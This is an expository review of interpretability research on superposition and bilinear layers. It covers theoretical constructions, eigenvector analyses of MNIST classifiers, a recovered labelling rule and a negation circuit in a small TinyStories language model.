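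If i and j are the only features on, a unit outputs 4 if its weights for them agree and 0 if they differ. These outputs contribute 2 and 0 to the average, so the reading is close to 1. If only i is on, every unit outputs 1 and contributes ½ or −½ at random, so the reading is close to 0. The same happens for any other pair. With 10,000 units the typical error is around 0.01, and the same units serve every pair of features. No unit is dedicated to a particular pair, so inspecting units one by one would not reveal the interactions, but the weights still determine the strength of each interaction exactly.

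### Computing many ANDs with few units

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this task for ReLU layers. The input has m on-off features, of which at most s are on. The layer must represent the AND of every pair so that a linear readout recovers each AND to within a small error ε. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the obvious solution uses one unit per pair, or m(m − 1)/2 units in total.

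Their construction connects each unit to a small random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the units connected to both i and j approximates their AND. If both are on, each of these units outputs 1, or more if it is also connected to a third active feature. If i is on but j is off, a unit responds only if it is connected to another active feature. Such extra connections are rare because the subsets are small and few features are on. For fixed s and ε, the number of units needed grows only as a power of log m.

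This assumes that each input feature has its own dimension. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width is about m^(2/3) according to the abstract and about √m according to one of the theorems, ignoring logarithmic factors. Random, untrained ReLU weights also work, and a corollary allows m to be any fixed power of the width in that case. Hänni and colleagues take this as a warning that interpretability researchers may be able to read a feature from a network's activations even though the network never uses it.

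An earlier post by Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, considers units that square their input instead of applying ReLU. If the features are stored as nearly perpendicular directions in r dimensions, and the hidden units supply every product of two coordinates, then any quadratic function of the stored vector x is a linear readout of the hidden units. One such function is (x·f_i)(x·f_j), where f_i and f_j are the directions of features i and j. It is close to 1 if both features are on and close to 0 otherwise, with an error that grows with the square of the number of active features. A bilinear layer can compute each product of two coordinates with a single unit.

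The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with r, and the layer needs about r² units. A layer of width d can therefore handle a number of features that is exponential in √d, whereas the post's ReLU construction handles about d^(3/2). Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob found the difference surprising and left open whether it is a real advantage of quadratic units. The gap has since narrowed. The 2024 proof for random ReLU weights is based on the idea from the quadratic case, but uses the sign of each product of weights instead of the product. ReLU units can also approximate a square piecewise, using several units per square.

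These results show that a layer can compute in superposition without clipping. For pairwise products of on-off features, the bilinear layer is at least as well suited as ReLU. However, the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Thresholds, which bilinear readouts lack, still matter when a network has to make definite decisions. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a stored vector needs if a separate threshold unit reads the AND of each pair of features directly from it. Suppose k of the m features are on, and log k is small compared with log m. With the threshold halfway between the readings for one and two active inputs, all the outputs are very likely to be correct above about 8k log m dimensions. The best threshold reduces this to 2k log m. It is higher than the halfway point because pairs with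 at least one feature off far outnumber pairs with both on, so there are more chances of a false positive.

Thresholds also stop errors from building up over several layers. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push readings back towards 0 and 1, which allows deep networks to compute in superposition. A ReLU layer can do this for a single reading with two units, because 2ReLU(z − ¼) − 2ReLU(z − ¾) is 0 for any z below ¼ and 1 for any z above ¾. A quadratic can't reduce small errors near both 0 and 1. If it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, its slopes there add up to 2, so reducing small errors near one value increases them near the other. For example, z² turns an error of 0.1 on an absent feature into 0.01, but turns a reading of 1.1 into 1.21. This is reasonable if most features are off. Two bilinear layers in sequence can reduce small errors near both values by computing the polynomial 3z² − 2z³.

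### What trained ReLU networks do

To test whether training finds such solutions, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute absolute values. A ReLU layer can do this exactly with two units per feature, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). They gave the network 100 features, with strengths between −1 and 1, but only 40 hidden units. When each feature was on at least 30% of the time, every unit served a single feature. At 10%, a few units served several features, and at 0.1%, all of them did.

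In one network, two features share a unit. The unit reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1, the unit's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but also an incorrect 4 to B's. When B is −1, the value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and an error of only ¼ to A's. When A is positive, another unit subtracts a large amount from B's output, and the final ReLU clips the result to zero. A bilinear layer could not copy this arrangement because it relies on clipping.

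Later work shows that the choice of loss can determine whether computation in superposition appears. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied a model that seemed to compute more functions than it had units. They traced its advantage to an unintended shortcut, a term that mixed the inputs into the training targets. The advantage vanished when they removed the term.

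*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed that shortcut and trained 50 ReLU units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, each active 2% of the time. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Ignoring half of the features is about 28 times worse on the fourth-power loss.

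The network gave each feature a code of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values for one feature onto the units of another feature's code, the second feature's output was always the strongest. They could describe the network almost completely with the list of codes and three numbers: the input weight for units in the code, the input weight for units outside it, and the scale of the output weights. The loss of this simplified network was only 1.13 times that of the original. The sparse codes resemble the random subsets in the theoretical construction by Hänni and colleagues. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in ReLU networks trained on the AND task itself, so training does not always produce that construction.

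### Mixing when there is no shortage of room

A bilinear layer can also spread features over shared dimensions when it has no need to. A small network trained on modular addition provides an example. Adding numbers modulo N is like adding hours on a clock, and a network can solve it by turning each number into an angle and storing the cosine and sine. It then needs the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

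whose right-hand side consists of products. A bilinear layer computes them exactly, while a ReLU layer can only approximate them.

The network used two frequencies, or two ways of winding the numbers around the circle. Its embedding had four dimensions, just enough for the cosine and sine of each frequency, but every dimension mixed both frequencies. The bilinear layer's weights were all close to 1 or −1, and rounding them to those values improved the loss. Multiplying the embedding by a suitable matrix, and reversing the change in the next layer, separated the frequencies and made the bilinear weights sparse without changing what the network computed.

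One explanation is that mixing makes the outputs larger. The loss for such classification tasks keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, so training favours larger outputs even after the network's answers are correct. Let H be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Mixing two features with H and then unmixing them with H doubles both, whereas two identity matrices leave them unchanged. So if no weight can exceed 1 in size, mixing is a way to amplify the signal.

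This explanation holds only if each weight is limited separately. The usual penalty, weight decay, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and √2 times the identity achieves the same doubling with the same sum of squares. Weight decay alone therefore does not favor the mixture.

A dimension that carries two features doesn't prove that the network was short of dimensions. The rows of L and R in this network mix frequencies. This mixing affects how the network stores the features between layers but not how the tokens interact, so multiplying the embedding into the bilinear tensor cancels it.

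### Opposites along one direction

Gated layers may be biased toward storing features as opposite pairs. A ReLU unit can only add a positive multiple of its output direction, whereas a bilinear or SwiGLU unit can also subtract it, as Gerstner and Schütze's unit for "review" does when the evidence is against that word. A single gated unit can therefore write two mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. This argument is plausible, but it only concerns what the layer makes easy, and no experiment has measured whether gated models contain more opposite pairs than ReLU models.

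Reading opposite pairs is harder than writing them. A bilinear layer without biases cannot distinguish the two features from this coordinate alone. It can if it multiplies the coordinate by something else, such as a context feature, because the product keeps the sign.

A bias also solves the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through an example with two on-off features stored as z = a − b. ReLU estimates a as max(0, z), which is wrong only when both features are on. If each is on with probability p, the ReLU estimates explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each feature. This share approaches 100% as p falls, while the best linear readout never explains more than half. The bilinear unit z(z + 1)/2, where the +1 is the bias, gives 1 at z = 1 and 0 at both 0 and −1, so it matches ReLU for these inputs. It makes small errors when features have intermediate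 strengths. For example, it gives −⅛ instead of 0 when a is off and b is on at strength ½.

### Gates that keep a threshold

ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two linear functions of the input, as a bilinear layer does, but first apply a nonlinearity to one of them. In the 120-degree example, a ReGLU unit whose two rows both equal a feature's direction squares positive readings and sets negative ones to zero. Without biases, the readings are (1, 0, 0) for A alone and (¼, ¼, 0) for A and B together. When A and B are both present, ReGLU avoids the false reading of C that a bilinear layer without biases produces, but its readings of A and B are weaker than ReLU's.

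For SwiGLU, the result depends on the size of the gate's weights. With the same rows, and the output scaled so that A alone gives a reading of 1, the readings for A and B together are about (0.21, 0.21, 0.37). The absent feature C has the largest reading because the sigmoid factor in Swish is not yet close to 0 at these small gate values. Multiplying the gate row by ten and rescaling the output to match gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.00), as in ReGLU. A SwiGLU layer can therefore handle interference like a bilinear layer or like a thresholded one, so results from bilinear toy models may not carry over to it.

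The closest experiments change the output function in Elhage and colleagues' model. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared ReLU with five alternatives. With SiLU (also called Swish) and GELU, units rarely represented more than two features, and the smallest model, which has a single dimension, often represented only one feature at sparsities where it represented two with ReLU. *Minor interpretability exploration 2* extended the comparison to 26 functions other than ReLU and found large differences in superposition but little difference in loss. Squaring the ReLU's output had no significant effect on superposition, which hints that the threshold matters more than how fast the function grows above it. None of these functions multiplies two projections, so the experiments don't test gated layers.

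### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing superposition in bilinear and ReLU networks trained on the same toy task. The closest work is a 2022 model by Scherlis and colleagues. According to Hänni and colleagues, a few quadratic units in this model approximate polynomials of degree two. The model's inputs are not in superposition.

A fair comparison would need a task that suits both layers. Both can compute ANDs of on-off features, whereas absolute values favour ReLU and products of continuous inputs favour the bilinear layer. The networks should have equal numbers of parameters, which gives the bilinear one fewer hidden units. The bilinear network should also be trained with and without biases, because the triangle example depends on them.

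The experiment could measure how many features each network stores per dimension as sparsity increases, which Elhage and colleagues estimate from the total squared length of the feature directions. It could also measure the angles between those directions, the errors when one, two or three features are on, and how many interactions share each hidden unit. Feature strengths should vary in some runs, because clipping has its clearest advantage when they vary. The experiment should also use more than one loss, since squared error alone could make either network look incapable of computing in superposition.

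## Image classifiers read from their weights

The algebra does not show whether trained layers have interaction matrices with only a few large eigenvalues, or whether a person can interpret the corresponding eigenvectors. Image classifiers are convenient for checking this because the eigenvectors can be displayed as pictures. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear classifiers on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format.

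### From weights to pictures

The main classifier has one bilinear layer and no biases. An embedding matrix E turns the 784 pixels of an image into 512 numbers. The bilinear layer computes 512 products from these numbers, and a final matrix, the head, turns the products into ten scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Each digit's row of the head serves as its output direction u, so each digit has its own 512-by-512 interaction matrix and 512 eigenvectors. An eigenvector v acts on the embedded image Ex, but v·(Ex) equals (Eᵀv)·x, so the vector p = Eᵀv gives the same projection directly from the pixels. It has one entry per pixel, which makes it a picture. A digit's score is then

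Σ_i λ_i (p_i·x)².

Computing the pictures requires no images from the dataset.

Pearce and colleagues show the positive entries of p in blue and the negative ones in red. Ink on the blue part of the picture raises p·x by an amount b, and ink on the red part lowers it by an amount r, so the eigenvector contributes λ(b − r)² to the score. When b and r can only be 0 or 1, (b − r)² is the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

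This behaviour makes it easy to build an edge detector. If an eigenvector is blue on one side of a line and red on the other, the two sides cancel over a uniformly bright patch but not over an edge, where only one side is bright. The top Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors work this way, and the one for trousers detects the gap between the legs.

### What the digit eigenvectors respond to

The top positive eigenvector for a digit usually shows either a stroke specific to that digit or something close to the whole digit. For 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the upper horizontal stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they mostly respond to ink that would make the image a different digit. The top negative eigenvector for 5 matches an upward curve in the upper right, where a 5 has a horizontal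 stroke, and the one for 4 matches a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9.

Evidence against a digit seems to matter at least as much as evidence for it. The paper prints eigenvalues for four digits (2, 4, 5 and 6), and for each one the eigenvalue largest in magnitude is negative. For 5 it is −0.18, while the largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14. In one test image, a badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, but the classifier got it right because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 much less than 6 and 8. It misclassified another image, a 2 that looked like a 7, because the flat top and steep diagonal matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to more curved strokes.

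Interpreting one eigenvector at a time can be misleading. In an earlier classifier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the three images with the strongest response to the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector for 1 responds to a horizontal line across the middle, which a 4 has, so they expected the two responses to cancel. Although each eigenvector contributes independently to the score, its meaning can depend on the others.

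The classifier's predictions also don't uniquely determine the eigenvector pictures, because only the differences between the ten scores affect the prediction. Adding the same matrix to all ten interaction matrices would leave every prediction unchanged but could change every eigenvector. Decomposing the difference between two digits' scores avoids this ambiguity.

### How many eigenvectors matter, and whether they recur

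Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. Pearce and colleagues tested whether the rest matter by keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and measuring the classifier's accuracy. They report that a handful per digit is enough to bring the loss of accuracy down to 0.01%. That would be one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000, and the plot they cite only goes down to 0.1%, so the exact figure deserves some caution. In the earlier experiments, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, so a hundred pictures, each with a signed weight, reproduce nearly all of the classifier's accuracy.

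Similar top eigenvectors also emerge when training is repeated from different random weights. Between classifiers of the same size, the top eigenvectors for a digit have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in 784 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, although any two pictures of the same digit would be more similar than that. Pearce and colleagues tested sizes from 30 to 1,000 dimensions and found that larger classifiers agreed more closely. Classifiers of different sizes agree less. In the earlier experiments, the top eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional classifier had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in a 300-dimensional one, but many of the pairs still looked alike.

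The instability of eigenvectors with close eigenvalues therefore doesn't seem to affect the leading ones on MNIST much.

### Noise, weight decay and stray pixels

Training affects how readable the pictures are. Without regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, the top eigenvectors put large weights on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Few digits reach that far, so these pixels can only help with a few unusual training images. Researchers can therefore see the overfitting in the weights without testing the classifier on new data.

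Adding random noise to every pixel during training removes most of the stray weights, because it makes them disturb the projection on every image. Without noise, a weight on a pixel that is almost always dark rarely affects the projection. Noise ε changes the projection from p·x to p·x + p·ε, and the variance of p·ε is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of p.

Moderate noise also improves accuracy. Pearce and colleagues trained five classifiers with increasing noise, and their test accuracies were 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. The last classifier was trained with noise whose vector length was about three times that of a typical digit, which leaves the digit heavily distorted but still recognisable. Its eigenvectors looked the most like digits, so beyond a certain point, adding noise makes the eigenvectors clearer but lowers accuracy.

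Weight decay, the penalty on the sum of the squared weights, barely changes what the top eigenvectors look like, but it pushes the small eigenvalues towards zero. A likely reason is that a hidden unit with rows l and r contributes a matrix of magnitude |l||r|, which requires a sum of squared weights of at least 2|l||r|. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the unit's strength, and such penalties tend to eliminate weak components instead of shrinking all components equally.

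To count the eigenvalues that matter, Pearce and colleagues used

(Σ_i |λ_i|)² / Σ_i λ_i²,

which equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. By this measure weight decay lowers the number, while input noise raises it. The main text of the paper says that noise lowers the rank, but the appendix it cites for this reports the opposite, and the appendix has the measurements. Noise seems to produce more specialised eigenvectors, and more of them. Depending on the two settings, the count ranged up to roughly 180 out of 512. Low rank is therefore partly a result of the training settings, and someone who wants a readable classifier would use both measures, as Pearce and colleagues did for their main results.

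Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had little effect on the eigenvectors, even at high rates. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images smoothed the stray patches near the edge but did not remove them. Large shifts also split one pattern into several eigenvectors at different positions, which raised the rank.

### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

With ordinary digits, nobody knows in advance what the right eigenvectors are, so a 2023 puzzle whose labels follow a known rule offers a firmer test. The AI researcher Stephen Casper trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST images into two classes, then challenged others to recover the sorting rule, which he kept secret from them, from the network. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted a problem the solvers had not picked themselves.

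Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found the answer by studying the network's activations. In a layer of 200 neurons, they identified 48 that responded to a particular image of a 1 and 31 that responded to the same image with black and white swapped. The other 121 did nothing useful. If either group was active enough, the network put the image in class 1. They then found a formula by trial and error. Let x be the input image, let t be the image of the 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and let s = x·(t − ½). The formula assigns images to class 0 if s is within a certain range and to class 1 otherwise. It matched the network's labels on 96.2% of images.

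Casper's actual rule used the distance between x and t, measured as the sum of their absolute pixel differences. It put images with a small or large distance in class 1 and those with a medium distance in class 0. The two descriptions almost agree. If x also runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of t is 0 or 1, the distance is a constant minus 2s, so a band of distances corresponds to a band of values of s.

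Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network because it is not bilinear, so they did not solve the original challenge. They trained their own bilinear classifier on a version of the task in which the label is "true" for images with a high cosine similarity to the target or its negative. They took the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as u and found one large eigenvalue, 0.19. The next largest were 0.02 and −0.04. The top eigenvector shows the target image and is enough to do the task. Those with smaller eigenvalues seem to fit peculiarities of the training data, such as diagonal strokes, and disappear with stronger regularisation.

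The rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well. If the band has centre c and half-width w, an image is in class 1 when (s − c)² is greater than w². The difference between these two factorises as

(s − c)² − w² = (s − c − w)(s − c + w),

which is a single bilinear unit with biases. The square responds to both the target and its negative, so one eigenvector does the work of both groups of neurons in the convolutional network. The formula also shows why this classifier needed biases when the others did not: without them it can neither move the centre of the band nor set its width.

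The experiment is still a useful check because the eigenvector came from the weights alone, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the dataset and a hint that showed them the target. But Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer, and a picture of a 1 is easy to recognise when you expect it. Casper regretted giving the hint, which let one person find the rule without looking inside the network. He also called his challenges "completely toy".

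In his other challenge, he trained a transformer to label pairs of numbers by a complicated formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover the formula from the network, because it had learned to interpolate between nearby examples. This suggests a limit of any such method, since even an exact decomposition of a network's weights reveals only the function the network learned, which may not be the rule that produced its labels.

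### Attacks built from the weights

If an eigenvector matters to a prediction, changing the input along the right direction should change the prediction. Pearce and colleagues tested this with adversarial masks, fixed patterns added to an image to make the classifier mistake it for a chosen digit. Attackers usually find such patterns by running the network many times and adjusting the input. Pearce and colleagues instead constructed the masks from the eigenvectors, with no further training and without running the network.

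An eigenvector itself makes a poor mask because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Suppose two eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first to an input raises the projection on the first by 1, but also raises the projection on the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Pearce and colleagues computed such a mask for each of a set of top positive eigenvectors by taking the pseudo-inverse of the matrix they form. Adding c times the mask for eigenvector v to the embedded image x changes v's contribution from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + c)² and leaves the contributions of the other eigenvectors in the set unchanged.

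Although the classifier had trained with noise, the masks for the digit 3 lowered its accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and it mistook more images for a 3. The masks do not look like a 3, although the eigenvectors do.

The decomposition is exact, so an eigenvector is guaranteed to have some effect on the output. The experiment shows that a few eigenvectors affect the output enough to change predictions on real images, where thousands of smaller terms also contribute. It doesn't confirm the human description of an eigenvector. A mask that looks nothing like a 3 can activate an eigenvector that looks like one, so "responds to 3s" is true of ordinary images but not of all inputs.

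Pearce and colleagues made a second set of masks for a classifier trained without regularisation, restricting them to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of images. These masks also caused more errors than the shuffled versions. The stray weights visible in the eigenvectors were therefore a real weakness, which the researchers located in the weights and could exploit by hand. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later used a bilinear network's weights to detect a planted backdoor. Their method compares whole networks, so nobody has to spot the backdoor in a picture.

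### Why digits are an easy case

The simple structure that the eigenvectors reveal in MNIST classifiers may owe as much to the task as to the bilinear layer. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximated a ReLU classifier for MNIST with a quadratic function that explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) described MNIST as solvable with linear models and turned to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers on which a linear model gets only 23%. A one-layer bilinear classifier reached 83.8% on SVHN, compared with 85.7% for one with ReLU.

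The classifier is also shallow, so its head provides ten meaningful output directions without extra work. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) decomposed a maze-solving agent with bilinear convolutions. They took output directions from the agent's possible actions or trained separate probes to find directions for objects in the maze.

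Adding a second layer makes an MNIST classifier harder to interpret from its weights. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed a two-layer classifier by using each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue. For 6, the positive eigenvector traced back to sharp strokes specific to a 6, and the negative one traced back partly to vague shapes resembling a 6. They guessed that an image that merely resembles a 6 activates the vague shapes, which lower the score, but not the sharp strokes needed to outweigh them. The pattern recurred across digits, but they did not test this explanation.

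Image classifiers are also easier to interpret because their eigenvectors can be displayed as images, and a reader can see that one resembles the top of a 5. A language model's eigenvectors have no such visual form, and researchers usually interpret them by looking at the text that activates them, which requires data as well as the weights.

Finally, a digit classifier has little need for superposition. Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make 100 directions, which could fit in the 512-dimensional embedding without overlapping. Eigenvectors for different digits do overlap, which the masks had to take into account, but the classifier never has to store more features than it has dimensions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well eigenvectors work when features outnumber dimensions.

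## A negation circuit in a small language model

The digit classifiers had room to store every feature separately. A language model probably does not, so it is a harder test of whether eigenvectors stay readable when features overlap. Pearce and colleagues looked for circuits in bilinear transformers trained on text. A circuit is a small group of features and weights that together carry out one identifiable step.

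### The model and its features

Their main example comes from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters. They trained it on a cleaned-up version of TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, about a fifth of which were exact duplicates. The vocabulary has only 4,096 tokens, all lowercase. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, and each feed-forward layer is a bilinear layer with 2,048 hidden units and no biases.

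Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream just before each feed-forward layer and on the layer's output, and used the features these SAEs learned. Each SAE has 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions. They took an output feature's encoder direction as u and computed the feature's interaction matrix Q from u and the weights.

These SAEs use TopK, which keeps the 30 largest feature values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Q determines a feature's value before this step, but whether the feature is active afterward also depends on the values of the other features.

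### How the layer handles "not"

The circuit is in layer 4. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example of a readable circuit, so it is not evidence of how common such circuits are.

The circuit computes two output features, both of which respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues call them the not-good and not-bad features, after the phrases they help to complete. In one story, a mother tells a girl to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe. The danger in the story would by itself favour negative words, but after "not" a positive word is likely.

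The two features write to the residual stream in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975, an angle of about 167 degrees), so together they take up little more than one dimension. Gated layers may favour opposite pairs like this one, but one pair doesn't show that bilinear models form more of them than ReLU models do.

The strongest interactions for the not-good feature resemble an AND gate. Input features that favour negative words interact strongly with features for negation. Features of either kind hardly interact with themselves, so neither kind can activate the not-good feature alone. A feature for positive contexts interacts with negation in the opposite direction and lowers the not-good feature's activation.

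The eigenvectors explain how this works. Q has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, like the eigenvalues ½ and −½ of the AND gate x₁x₂. In an idealised version of the circuit, a negative context has projection a on both eigenvectors, while negation has projection b on the positive one and −b on the negative one. The output is then

0.62(a + b)² − 0.66(a − b)².

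The table gives the result when each active feature has strength 1. A positive context counts as a = −1.

| Active features | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative context | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Negation | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Negative context and negation | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Positive context and negation | 0 | −2.64 | −2.64 |

A single feature activates both eigenvectors about equally, and the two contributions cancel. Adding negation to a negative context doubles the projection on the positive eigenvector and removes the projection on the negative one.

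The trained features follow this pattern only roughly, but when Pearce and colleagues plotted them against the two eigenvectors, the groups formed separate clusters. Two directions that don't come from the SAEs also fell in these clusters: the difference between the unembedding vectors of "bad" and "good", and the layer's input when a text begins with "not". This supports interpreting the clusters as sentiment and negation.

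The features that contribute to the circuit include ones labelled "dangerous actions", "nervous / worried" and "negation of attribute", but also "body parts", which has no obvious connection to sentiment. The not-good feature is broader than its name suggests. Its strongest examples include a boy who never recovered from an illness and a girl who couldn't find her jacket, so it seems to respond generally to negation in unhappy parts of a story.

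The SAE has separate features for danger, worry and sad endings, while the two eigenvectors combine them into one direction. This makes the circuit easier to understand, because the layer uses only what these features have in common. In general, though, blending overlapping features is usually a weakness of eigenvectors.

### What the two eigenvectors leave out

The approximation from the two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. A straight-line fit therefore explains 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively. The other 510 eigenvectors account for the rest.

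Part of the remainder is interference from unrelated features. Interactions between pairs of different features have a standard deviation of 0.004, which is small compared with the interactions in the circuit. But 30 active features form 435 pairs. If the features are equally strong and the interactions have random signs, their sum is typically about 21 (√435) times as large as a single interaction. The interference is then equivalent to one interaction of about 0.08, which the circuit's own interactions must exceed to control the output.

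The same figure gives a rough estimate of how much of Q the two eigenvectors capture. If the input features are spread evenly over the 512 dimensions, the squared entries of Q add up to about 512² × 0.004², or 4.2. That sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the two largest account for 0.62² + 0.66², or 0.82. On this estimate, the two eigenvectors account for only a fifth of the total, and the approximation works as well as it does because the inputs that activate the feature align with them.

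Pearce and colleagues did not report testing whether removing the two eigenvectors worsens the model's predictions after "not". The decomposition guarantees that the eigenvectors affect the layer's output, but later layers could compensate for their removal. For the image classifiers, they tested the effect on predictions directly with adversarial masks.

### Approximating other features

To find out whether other features are equally simple, Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for the SAE output features of three models. One was the TinyStories model. The other two were trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 335 million. In each model they used a layer about two thirds of the way through, and for each feature they considered only inputs on which it was active.

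A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and the average rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. For nine randomly chosen features of the largest model, using two eigenvectors gave correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, with seven above 0.75. Low correlations generally occurred only for features with weak activations.

The result holds in models five and ten times the size of the first, which is encouraging, but the measure is lenient. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and correlation ignores errors in the overall scale of the approximation. Restricting the test to active features also hides the effect of the negative eigenvectors. For the AND gate x₁x₂, the positive eigenvector alone gives (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which is correct when both inputs are 1 but gives ¼ instead of 0 when one is 1 and the other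 is 0. The test excludes the second case because the feature is inactive. Over all inputs the correlations were generally lower, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to the many inputs with low activations.

Low rank also makes single features much easier to read than whole layers. In the TinyStories model, a reader can inspect two eigenvectors for an output feature instead of a 512-by-512 matrix. Describing all 2,048 output features in a layer this way still takes about 2.1 million numbers, two thirds as many as the 3.1 million in the layer's three weight matrices.

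### Why longer SAE training matters

The quality of the approximation depends heavily on how long the SAE is trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one feed-forward layer in the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Loss recovered |
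|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

"Loss recovered" conventionally measures how well the language model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, with 1 meaning no loss in performance. The first SAE scores nearly as well as the last on this measure and on reconstruction error, but the mean correlation more than tripled from the first to the last.

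In the SAEs with less training, the correlations formed two groups, one low and one high, and with more training, features moved to the high group. How often a feature was active had little to do with how well two eigenvectors approximated it, so features becoming rarer doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Pearce and colleagues describe the change as a "hidden" transition near convergence.

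One possible explanation is that an undertrained SAE's features blend several of the layer's computations. If an encoder direction mixes ten unrelated AND gates, its interaction matrix is a sum of ten matrices, and two eigenvectors can't capture it. Further training could separate the mixture without reducing the reconstruction error much, because the dictionary as a whole could already reproduce the outputs. This explanation would also account for the two groups, but nobody has tested it.

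If the explanation is right, researchers could use the correlation to check whether an SAE's features match the layer's computations, which the usual measures don't test. But it would be circular to choose an SAE for its high correlation and then cite that correlation as evidence that the layer is simple.

The experiment covers one layer, with one SAE for each training time, and the correlation was still rising for the longest run. Even the longest-trained SAE averaged a correlation of 0.59 using two eigenvectors, less than the 0.65 that a single eigenvector gave in the wider test. The larger dictionaries in this experiment, with 16 features per dimension, may partly explain the difference. Low rank therefore depends on the SAE as well as the layer.

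### How much comes from the weights

The main objection to calling the method weight-based is its dependence on data. In the negation circuit, the interaction strengths come from the weights, but the input features, output features and their labels come from data. If an SAE has not learned a feature for some rare kind of input, the analysis cannot include that feature.

SAEs also don't give a unique set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), cited in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, reports this problem. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) write that researchers tend to assume every feature has a meaning, although some of what a feature does comes from the SAE's training objective. They infer the roles of features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 from weights, without activation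 data, and check the results by removing features. But the features still come from an SAE trained on data.

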